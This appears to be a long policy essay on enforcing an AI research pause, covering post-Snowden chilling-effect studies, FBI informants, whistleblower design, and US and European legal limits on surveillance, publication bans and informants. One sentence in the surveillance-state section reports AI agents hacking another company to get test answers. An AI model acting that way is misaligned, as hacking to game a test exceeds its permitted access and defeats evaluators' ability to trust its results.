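A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear surveillance, reports or punishment. Researchers got a chance to look for one in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. The surveillance had existed for years, so any sudden change in behaviour would come from people learning about it.

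*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined 81 million page views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney took the subjects from a government list of terms for monitoring social media and asked 415 internet users how sensitive they found each one. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them.

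"Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped by almost 25% in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance began. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterward they fell by about 26,000 a month. These figures exclude the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. But traffic to the whole English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that June, so the disclosures could explain only about ten percentage points of the drop. Views of articles about infrastructure, which readers had little reason to think sensitive, fell by only 2%.

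The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the study's careful method but noted that it counted only desktop views. Readers were moving to phones at the time.

The dispute went to court when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used Penney's analysis as evidence. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) argued that views had peaked in April 2013 and begun to fall in May, before the public had heard of Snowden. The bombing of the Boston Marathon on 15 April probably sent many readers to articles about explosives. He also found that the mobile share of Wikipedia's traffic grew from 12% to 32% during the study period. After he roughly adjusted for this, views of the 48 articles in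 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier levels.

The move to phones could account for much of the long decline. If total readership had stayed constant, the move would have reduced desktop views by 23% over the 32 months. Because the move was gradual, it explains a sudden drop in June less well, but the Boston bombing and the usual summer dip may explain part of that drop. Penney replied that a break in June fitted the data better than one in nearby months. Salzberg answered that a model with only one break was wrong whichever month it used. He was working for the defendant, but others can check the data behind his points about timing and mobile traffic.

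The court never settled the statistical question. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, a judge ruled in December 2019 that Wikimedia lacked standing to sue because it had too little evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications.

Search data suggest a smaller effect. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) tracked 282 Google search terms in 11 countries. Vice reported that nearly 6,000 people had rated how much trouble or embarrassment each term might cause. Searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about 2.2 percentage points.

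Fear of the government didn't fully explain the pattern. The statistician Lumley (2014) pointed out that Americans also searched less for other sensitive subjects, so either something else had changed or people were also worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography. In the Lawfare interview *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker said that users abroad searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder" as well as terms such as "anthrax". A later version of the study adjusted for more variables and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, as Salzberg noted.

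People also took few steps to protect themselves. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, a study of American internet users, found that the number using Tor, software that hides a person's browsing, rose by at most 10%, and only from the third to the fifth week after the disclosures. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% in the first week, then fell below their earlier level. This suggests that interest in privacy faded quickly, but people can avoid a sensitive subject without installing software or reading about privacy.

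These studies provide evidence of a modest chilling effect in the first months and little evidence of a lasting one. Wikipedia readers, however, were doing something legal and faced almost no risk of punishment. A researcher whose work is close to what a ban prohibits could lose a career or go to prison, and can avoid that risk by changing subjects. The scientists in the China Initiative survey were closer to that position, and they appear to have been much more afraid.

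### How the FBI used its informants

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began its counterintelligence programme, COINTELPRO, in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party. Over the next 15 years it extended the programme to the Ku Klux Klan, Black political organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and friendships, tried to get people fired, and spread false rumours that loyal members of a group were informants.

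The programme relied on a large network of informants, whose targets widened in much the same way. The FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, for signs of communist influence for more than 25 years, although a report in the first year found that the organisation tended to avoid communists. In 1967, the bureau started recruiting informants in Black neighbourhoods to warn of riots. By 1972, it had about 7,400 of them and had asked some to report on bookshops and their customers.

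Few of these inquiries found a crime. Senator Frank Church's Senate committee, which investigated the FBI, cited an official estimate that only 1.3% of about 17,500 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 had led to a conviction. The FBI had learned of any activity in advance, legal or illegal, in only about 2% of them. Between 1960 and 1976, the FBI used some 1,300 informants against the Socialist Workers Party, a small legal party, including about 300 who were members. A federal judge found in 1986 that none had reported any planned violence or espionage, and awarded the party $264,000.

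The FBI caused some of this distrust deliberately. In 1971, activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and gave its files to newspapers. One memo recommended interviewing more dissenters because it would "enhance the paranoia" and convince them that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The bureau ended COINTELPRO weeks after the burglary, having not been stopped until then by any court, congressional committee or internal inspector.

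The Church Committee published its findings in 1976, and both houses of Congress set up permanent committees to oversee intelligence agencies. The same year, Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that required specific facts before the FBI could open a full domestic security investigation. Open domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to 626 by September 1976. But the guidelines were executive policy, and attorneys general loosened them in 1983, 2002 and 2008. Since 2008, agents have been able to use informants in a preliminary "assessment" without any factual basis for suspecting the target.

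An AI ban would have political opponents, including companies, advocates of open-source software and people who think AI will save lives. An informant looking for a covert project would probably meet many of them, since someone who breaks the ban may also campaign against it. The enforcement agency would need a rule against recording lawful opposition, and someone outside the agency would have to check its files for violations.

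### The case for reporting anyway

The narrowest proposals for an AI ban differ from all of these programmes. The Stasi chose its informers, usually refused volunteers, and answered to no independent court. COINTELPRO set out to weaken political groups. Under a narrow training ban, the main suspect would be a company with lawyers to defend it. An engineer could be asked to report that her employer had used more chips than it declared, and investigators could confirm this from records.

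Aviation is a more encouraging precedent. In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report safety problems, but many feared that it would use the reports to punish them. In 1976 it handed the system to NASA, which has no power to penalise pilots and removes names from the reports. NASA has since received more than a million reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Most of the reports concern mistakes, often the writer's own, so they are weak evidence of how willing people would be to accuse a colleague of a crime. But they show that members of a profession can routinely report problems in their own field when the recipient has no interest in punishing them.

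Failing to enforce a ban would also hurt people. Researchers who obeyed would lose their work to those who cheated, and if the ban's advocates are right about the danger, everyone else would bear the risk. Suppose the projects that informants could have stopped create a one in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, which most people would consider worse than the harm to 500 wrongly suspected researchers.

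That argument is hard to dismiss, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If the possible disaster is large enough, the argument would justify nearly any intrusion. It also assumes that more reporting means more safety. If investigators spend 20 working days on each of the 2,500 mistaken reports about ideas, they use 50,000 days a year, the full time of about 230 people, and this delays their work on real cases. Frightened researchers may also stop speaking to inspectors, who need their help to recognise new methods.

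Comparing one reporting rule with another is more useful than comparing reporting with no reporting. In the example, the rule on ideas leads colleagues to report 100 innocent researchers for every violator. An official who wanted to add it to a chip rule would have to show that those violators were dangerous enough to justify reporting so many innocent people.

### What makes informing costly

Vague offences do the most direct damage, because they cause more mistakes by both the people who file reports and the officials who review them. They also discourage legal research. A researcher who knows the chip limit can work right up to it, but one who doesn't know which ideas are forbidden has to avoid anything that might be close to them. Published examples and quick, binding answers to questions would help, as would a rule that an honest mistake on a form leads to a correction instead of a prosecution.

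Rewards prompt reports from people who would otherwise not have acted on a weak suspicion. The historical cases offer less evidence about this than about vagueness, since the Stasi's informers had varied motives and many acted out of political conviction. But if a reward persuaded just one more in every 100 colleagues of innocent researchers to report them, the number of mistaken reports in the original example would double. Governments could limit rewards to violations that records can confirm, and pay nothing for reports about ideas.

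A whistleblower's name should usually stay hidden from the employer, but the accusation shouldn't stay hidden from the accused, because people can't correct a false report they have never seen. East German students could lose a university place without learning who had described them as disloyal. An agency could protect its sources and still tell suspects, after a fixed period, what it had investigated and that it had closed the case. It could also forbid employers from acting on unproven reports.

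Even if malicious reports are rare, they may outnumber correct ones. Among 50,000 researchers, if one in 500 has a rival who invents a violation each year, that makes 100 false accusations, compared with 40 true ones. Penalties should apply only to people who knowingly lie, because punishing mistakes would silence honest witnesses. The office that receives reports therefore has to know who sent them, even if nobody else does. Fully anonymous tips could still justify checking a chip record, but they would be a poor reason to search somebody's home.

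Ethnic or political targeting can go unnoticed when the overall error rate looks acceptable. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 researchers are of Chinese origin, and colleagues wrongly report 2% of them but only a third of 1% of everyone else. The total is still about 500, but 400 of those people are of Chinese origin. An agency that published only its overall error rate would miss this. It would have to count reports, investigations and outcomes for each group, and let an outside body examine the individual cases.

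## What constitutions and human-rights law allow

An outside body that counts reports by ethnic group can expose discrimination after it happens. Courts can prevent some abuses earlier, by striking down part of a ban or throwing out the evidence behind a conviction. In the United States, the First Amendment limits government control of speech, the Fourth restricts searches, and the Fifth lets people refuse to incriminate themselves. An international agreement wouldn't remove these limits, because American courts have accepted since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't authorise what the Constitution forbids.

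### Publishing, coding and training

A research ban could prohibit publishing a training method, writing code for it, or running that code. American courts would probably treat these three acts differently.

Publishing is the hardest activity to ban. A scientific paper is speech, and a law that prohibits papers because of their ideas has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but the second requirement is harder to meet, because a ban on papers that might advance AI would cover thousands that pose no danger.

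The law on code comes largely from disputes over encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed an arms-export licence. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the department conceded after he sued that its rules didn't cover the paper, but it still claimed control over the source code and the instructions.

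A three-judge panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Judge Myron Bright joined her but saw merit in the dissent, which treated source code as mainly a tool for operating computers, according to the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions. That September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. People still cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, but the appeals court's opinion isn't binding.

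*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding, though only in four midwestern and southern states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function.

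A government defending a research ban would therefore argue that it restricts training code because of what the code does when run on thousands of chips. That argument is good against someone who runs the code but weaker against someone who posts it, because the main danger of posting it is that other researchers will learn the method by reading it.

Running a training job is the easiest of the three to restrict. A limit of 10²⁴ operations applies to a physical process in a data centre, whatever the model is for. *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card. Under that ruling, the government can restrict conduct that also expresses something if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing the message and restricts no more expression than that interest requires.

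Some recent scholarship could support a right to train models. In a paper for the think tank TechFreedom (2026), Corbin Barthold argues that AI outputs are information and that the public has a constitutional right to receive them. A lawyer could extend this argument by comparing a training ban to a ban on printing presses. The Supreme Court has been wary of laws that single out the means of speech, and in 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), mainly because no person decides what a model will output. Alan Rozenshtein argued the same year that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute a model's weights, because people don't use them to exchange ideas.

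Even if Barthold is right about outputs, a pause would leave existing models in service, so people could still get information from them. A right to train models would need the further argument that the government may not stop anyone from building a better source. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act moves in that direction, although a federal ban would override it. The Act allows state and local restrictions on the lawful private use of computers only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

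A criminal law must also be clear enough for people to know what it prohibits. Louisiana and Illinois once banned experiments on fetuses, and federal courts struck down both laws, in 1986 and 1990, partly because doctors couldn't tell an experiment from a new test or treatment. A ban on work that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence has a similar weakness. A limit on chips or computing operations avoids it.

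The government has much more freedom over what it pays for. From 2014 to 2017, it stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it could stop funding AI research in the same way. But private companies pay for most frontier AI research, which could continue without public money.

### Stopping publication in advance

An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts accept very few of them. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in an influential opinion that he would allow such an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

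Eight years later, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, decided that a magazine article met that test and blocked its publication. *The Progressive* had planned to print 3,350 words by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together without access to classified documents. Warren wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

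The order lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, other newspapers then published the secret information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court ruled on Warren's decision.

A government trying to suppress an AI paper could cite his reasoning, but it would have to show that this particular paper would cause immediate harm. That would be hard to show for most training methods, because a reader would still need chips, data and months of work to do any damage.

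Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from library books. No court has settled whether this born-secret rule is constitutional. When the rule was new, some scientists feared that publishing any finding might break the law, and advisers urged the Atomic Energy Commission to list what researchers could safely discuss.

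A later exception would suit AI better. Researchers can work openly on most new ways of separating isotopes until a method shows a "reasonable potential" to produce practical quantities of nuclear material, at which point it becomes secret. An AI rule could similarly take effect once a method had cut compute needs tenfold in a test of a specified size. Researchers would know when they had reached that threshold, but they would already have learned the method by then.

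Patent law gives officials another way to impose secrecy, as Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. The patent office screens every application against a classified list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to a defence agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order, which it can renew every year. The inventor then can't receive a patent and may go to prison for revealing the invention. The last readable list the government released, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats.

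At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect, and the government issued 356 that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The total rose to 6,543 in fiscal 2025, according to *Your patent sucks*, a discussion of patent law. Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received only 76 new orders from 2020 to 2024, and 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called orders of this kind "constitutionally suspect", but private inventors rarely challenge them. An inventor may not know why officials chose the application, and Nestor finds that courts may not hear the free-speech argument until the government has lifted the order.

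Secrecy orders would stop little AI research from spreading, because they affect only people who apply for a patent. An AI researcher can put a method online the day it works without applying for one.

Reviewing all AI papers before publication would affect more people and would require strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to block a film, and to prove that the law didn't protect it. Fletcher objected that the encryption rules let officials block publication indefinitely and gave them no clear criteria. A review board with published criteria, a deadline of perhaps two weeks and prompt access to a judge would have a better chance in court, but it would still have to justify each refusal.

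### What the encryption controls contained

The rules that Bernstein challenged tested whether a government can contain research that consists of ideas and code. The United States had classed encryption as a munition since the 1950s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and within two years the RSA algorithm made it practical. An NSA employee warned a professional society in 1977 that publishing such work might break export law. The agency later persuaded researchers to submit papers for voluntary review, an arrangement that lasted about a decade, until the field grew too large and commercial.

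Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Judge Marilyn Patel, who heard Bernstein's case in district court, said an exception for print "makes little or no sense", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. In January 2000, the Clinton administration lifted most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption.

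The controls had more effect on products. American companies sold browsers with 128-bit keys at home but exported versions with 40-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times fewer possible combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the short keys in eight days. Unlike Zimmermann, who needed only an internet connection, the companies complied because they had customers and addresses.

A ban on AI research might work better than the encryption rules, which left Americans free to share code with each other. An AI agreement would restrict research inside every member state, and a new training method is of limited use without a large cluster, whereas PGP ran on a home computer. But the encryption rules failed to keep ideas secret even when most people shared files over slow modems. A ban could probably keep a published method out of declared companies' models for years, though it would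 have little chance of withdrawing the method once somebody had posted it.

### Usage figures and private content

Monitoring must also comply with the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant for a search. The main exception for business records is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose most of their protection for information they give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court let police collect the numbers a suspect had dialled, without a warrant, because the telephone company already recorded them for its own purposes.

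Lu applies this distinction to cloud computing. A customer's name, payment details and chip-hours resemble dialled numbers, so the government could probably collect them without a warrant. The customer's code and training data resemble the conversation. She argues that encryption strengthens the claim to privacy because the customer has deliberately locked the provider out of the data, much as a traveller locks a suitcase. Other scholars disagree, including Orin Kerr, a specialist in computer searches, who compared encryption to writing in a foreign language, which doesn't stop police from translating a letter they have lawfully obtained.

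The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days of location records from a phone company, because the records reveal so much about people, who can hardly avoid carrying phones. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026 after Lu's analysis, goes further. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to get Google's data on phones within 150 metres of the building. Six justices held that this was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours of the suspect's movements and he had switched on location tracking himself. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't surrender their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

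The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. The government can probably still get a company's chip-hours without a warrant, because they reveal little about anyone's private life. One version of the MIRI draft would have inspectors monitor researchers' "whereabouts", but an agency that used phone data for this would need a warrant backed by probable cause, which it would not have for thousands of people who had merely worked in AI.

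Household electricity records have more legal protection than records from elsewhere. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house to look for cannabis lamps. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city conducted a search when its utility read household smart meters every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. A utility that screened homes for AI chips would lose that justification.

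The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a cloud provider can search its own systems for its own reasons. Lu warns that the provider becomes a government agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Courts have developed this rule in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires companies to report such images when they find them but not to look for them, and in 2020 the Sixth Circuit held that Google was therefore not acting for the government when it scanned users' files. Lu thinks the abandoned 2024 rule on foreign cloud customers wouldn't have made providers government agents either, because it required them to report only what they knew. A law ordering them to inspect training code probably would. Providers would struggle to show a business reason for the inspections, since they promise customers not to look at their code.

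Courts disagree about whether an official needs a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have required a warrant, while the Fifth and Sixth have not. An AI system that flagged suspicious training code would raise the same question, and many leading AI companies are in California, where the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule applies.

Lu also argues that ordering a company to build a way around its customers' encryption would be unconstitutional compelled speech, because the company would have to write code that contradicts its public promises. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the bureau got into the phone another way before any appeal. The argument depends on treating encryption as a statement about privacy, and a judge might see it only as a security feature.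 Her privacy argument seems stronger, since an order affecting every customer would expose many people who weren't suspected of anything.

Inspections of declared data centres would have a firmer legal basis. In most industries, if an owner refuses entry, an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that the site was chosen under a neutral inspection plan. The Supreme Court has also let inspectors enter a few closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, without a warrant. Congress could require a licence for large clusters and make inspection a condition, but the legal argument for those inspections wouldn't extend to a researcher's home.

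### Duties to report

A duty to report makes a company speak, so it can also violate the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use. Strict scrutiny is the default. A middle test for commercial speech requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, which most disclosure laws pass, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome.

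Judges now disagree about when the lenient test applies. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he used the middle test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed, and in July the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected a decision later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

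Lu expects courts to examine a rule that makes developers report opinions, such as whether a method brings superintelligence closer, much more strictly than one that requires only facts, such as owning 40,000 chips and using 700,000 chip-hours. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws that required online companies to report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation, and on how their products might expose children to harmful material. Both laws made companies take positions on contested subjects.

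The Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination doesn't cover companies, so a company can't refuse to declare a training run on the grounds that the declaration would reveal a crime. An individual might be able to. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for having an unregistered short-barrelled shotgun, because registering it would have meant confessing that he possessed it illegally. A researcher who kept 20 H100s at home in breach of a 16-chip limit could make the same argument.

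Congress fixed the gun law by barring prosecutors from using a registration against the person who filed it, and the Court accepted the new version in 1971. A chip register could give owners the same protection, or require them to register before possession became illegal. Neither solution would help much with a duty to report colleagues, because an engineer who had taken part in a banned run could stay silent unless the government promised immunity. An engineer who had only watched the run would still have to report it.

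### Informants

American courts limit informants far less than wiretaps. In 1962 Jimmy Hoffa, the president of the Teamsters union, was on trial in Nashville. Edward Partin, a local union official facing criminal charges, spent time in Hoffa's hotel suite and told federal agents about plans to bribe the jury. The government later paid Partin's wife $1,200 and didn't pursue the charges against Partin. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld Hoffa's conviction for jury tampering. Hoffa had chosen to confide in Partin, and the Fourth Amendment didn't protect his mistaken belief that Partin would keep the secret.

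*United States v. White* (1971) extended this reasoning to electronic equipment. An informant wore a hidden radio transmitter while he talked to White about drug deals in a restaurant, in a car and in both men's homes. Agents listened without a warrant, and the Supreme Court let the conviction stand. Four justices reasoned that White took the risk that a companion might transmit his words, just as he took the risk that the companion might repeat them. Justice Harlan dissented, warning that widespread bugging of this kind might "smother that spontaneity" on which ordinary conversation depends.

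Agents would have needed a judge's order to wiretap the same conversation. Federal law requires them to show probable cause, explain why other methods won't work and avoid recording irrelevant calls. The order lasts at most 30 days and is available only for crimes listed in the statute, and Congress would have to add AI offences to that list. But an agency could pay a researcher's laboratory partner to wear a microphone for a year without asking a court. The third-party doctrine drew on *Hoffa* and *White*. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* have narrowed it for phone records, but they don't protect what people tell their friends.

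The most important remaining limit on stings is entrapment, which prevents the government from convicting someone whom it persuaded to commit a crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), agents spent 26 months sending a Nebraska farmer letters from invented organisations before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't shown that he was willing to break the law before the agents approached him. An officer posing as a recruiter can therefore offer a researcher a job on a secret project and arrest her if she eagerly accepts, but prosecutors have a much weaker case if she refuses five times before giving in.

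Police also can't use an informant to do what an officer couldn't legally do. If investigators tell a laboratory technician to copy a colleague's private laptop, the technician becomes a government agent, and the investigators need a warrant. After prosecutors charge a suspect, they can't use an informant to draw out statements about that offence without the suspect's lawyer present. They must also tell the defence about payments and promises to a witness, so the jury can consider whether a reward influenced the testimony.

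These rules mostly help people who go on trial. A researcher whom an informant watched for years without finding anything may never learn of it, and has little chance of suing successfully over the fear of being watched alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to army surveillance of protesters because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a specific harm beyond the chilling effect on their speech. Protection for innocent people therefore has to come mainly from legislation and agency rules.

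The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits bounties. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man whose only crime was failing to declare the cash when he left the country. A fine of $1 million a day for a small experiment could fail the same test, although a court might accept it for a dangerous project. Private enforcement is also less legally secure than it was. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that letting informants sue under the False Claims Act unconstitutionally gives them the powers of a government official. Other courts had generally rejected that view.

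### European law

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects private life in Article 8 and expression in Article 10. A government can restrict either right if the restriction has a clear legal basis, serves a legitimate aim such as public safety, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but the EU can limit this freedom if the measure is proportionate. This means that the measure serves its purpose, no milder one would work as well, and the benefit justifies the harm.

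European law leaves more room than American law to ban a defined area of research. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. In *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let Italy stop a woman from donating her frozen embryos to science, partly because European countries disagree about the ethics of embryo research. Both bans cover a specific act. A ban on making AI more efficient would affect far more people and be harder to define, so it would be harder to justify as proportionate.

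Prior restraint is also easier to defend in Europe, but it is still hard to justify once the material is available elsewhere. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could temporarily stop newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer, but found that the ban became unjustified once the book was on sale in the United States.

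Europe is stricter about collecting data on everyone. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep records of all their customers' calls and internet connections. The court ruled in 2016 that governments can't require blanket retention even to fight serious crime. In 2020 it made an exception for genuine and present or foreseeable threats to national security, but only for a limited period and under independent review.

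Under these rulings, a government could probably require cloud companies to report customers who use more than 700,000 chip-hours, because the duty would affect few people and reveal little about them. It would have much more trouble requiring internet providers to keep everybody's traffic records in case someone is training a model across scattered sites. Blanket access to encrypted messages looks unlawful too. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that an order requiring Telegram to help decrypt messages violated Article 8, because weakening encryption for suspects would weaken it for everyone.

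European companies also have a little more protection when they report on themselves. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that the European Commission can demand documents and facts from a company but can't make it admit an offence. Under that rule, a law could require a company to report its chip-hours but not to answer "Did you break the ban?"

The two systems differ most clearly on informants. In *Bykov v. Russia* (2009), police sent an informant with a hidden transmitter to talk to a businessman suspected of ordering a murder, much as American agents had done with White. The European court found a violation of Article 8 because Russian law set almost no limits on such operations. European police can still use informants with microphones, but only under supervision and in circumstances set out in law. The court also held in *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998) that a trial was unfair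 because two undercover officers had incited a man to supply heroin when nothing suggested he would have done so without them.

### Which tools would survive

The table gives the likely legal position of each tool. Most of these assessments are predictions, because courts have not yet ruled on a ban on AI research.

| Tool | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on large training runs, with a chip register | Looks lawful | Looks lawful |
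| Company and cloud reports of chip-hours | Looks lawful | Looks lawful if narrow |
| Inspection of licensed data centres | Looks lawful | Looks lawful with safeguards |
| Informants and stings | Lawful, within entrapment rules | Lawful with clear rules and supervision |
| Very large fines and bounties | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Ban on small experiments | Doubtful, mainly because of vagueness | Possible if precise and proportionate |
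| Review of papers before publication | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| General access to encrypted customer data | Probably needs constitutional change | Probably violates the Convention |
| Phone tracking of all AI researchers | Probably needs constitutional change | Probably violates the Convention |
| General ban on publishing AI research | Probably needs constitutional change | Probably violates the Convention |

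Amending the US Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, so a government is more likely to ask judges to reinterpret it. Judges have sometimes agreed when they believed the danger was great enough. In 1979, federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision it repudiated in 2018. After an AI disaster, courts might approve measures that they would reject today.

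Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights, including privacy and expression, during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Article 15 could cover the first months of a pause, but suspending rights would be much harder to justify for a research ban that governments expected to last for decades.

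## Whether a democratic state could enforce a pause

Courts decide which enforcement powers a government may use. Voters and legislators decide whether to create those powers, and later whether to end them. Critics of a pause expect democracies to get one of these last two decisions wrong.

### The surveillance-state argument

Critics argue that because training keeps getting cheaper, a pause has to stop small groups as well as large companies. A small group needs only a few chips, so they think the authorities can find it only by watching people. They conclude that a democracy will either refuse to grant these surveillance powers, in which case the pause fails, or grant them and never take them back.

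Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued AI innovations) made the fullest version of this case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated from the human brain's computing power that a training run of about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost about $1 million, could eventually produce human-level AI. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a worldwide agreement made chips eleven times as expensive, progress at that rate would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would cut the cost further, and he thought they came mostly from small experiments and shared ideas. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

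The calculation assumes that chips keep improving at the old rate, which the MIRI draft would try to prevent by restricting chip research too. Matthew Barnett also said he would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. That reassurance is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have hacked another company to get test answers, but his estimate of what enforcement would take doesn't depend on it.

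In the same 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that governments probably couldn't agree on a global pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Belrose thought it more likely that only some countries would pause. Belrose expected that illegal laboratories would then rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would go to work for countries outside the agreement, and cheaper hardware would make enforcement harder every year.

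The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a related conclusion in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), but he treated surveillance as something that survival might require. He asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Preventing disaster in such a world would take extremely effective policing of everyone. He illustrated this with a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that every citizen would have to wear. Software would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send the police.

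Bostrom argued that a technology could be so cheap and destructive that nothing milder than this system would work, but he did not propose building it now. Critics of a pause agree that such a technology could exist, so their dispute with advocates is largely about whether AI will become one, and how soon.

### Pausing only the largest runs

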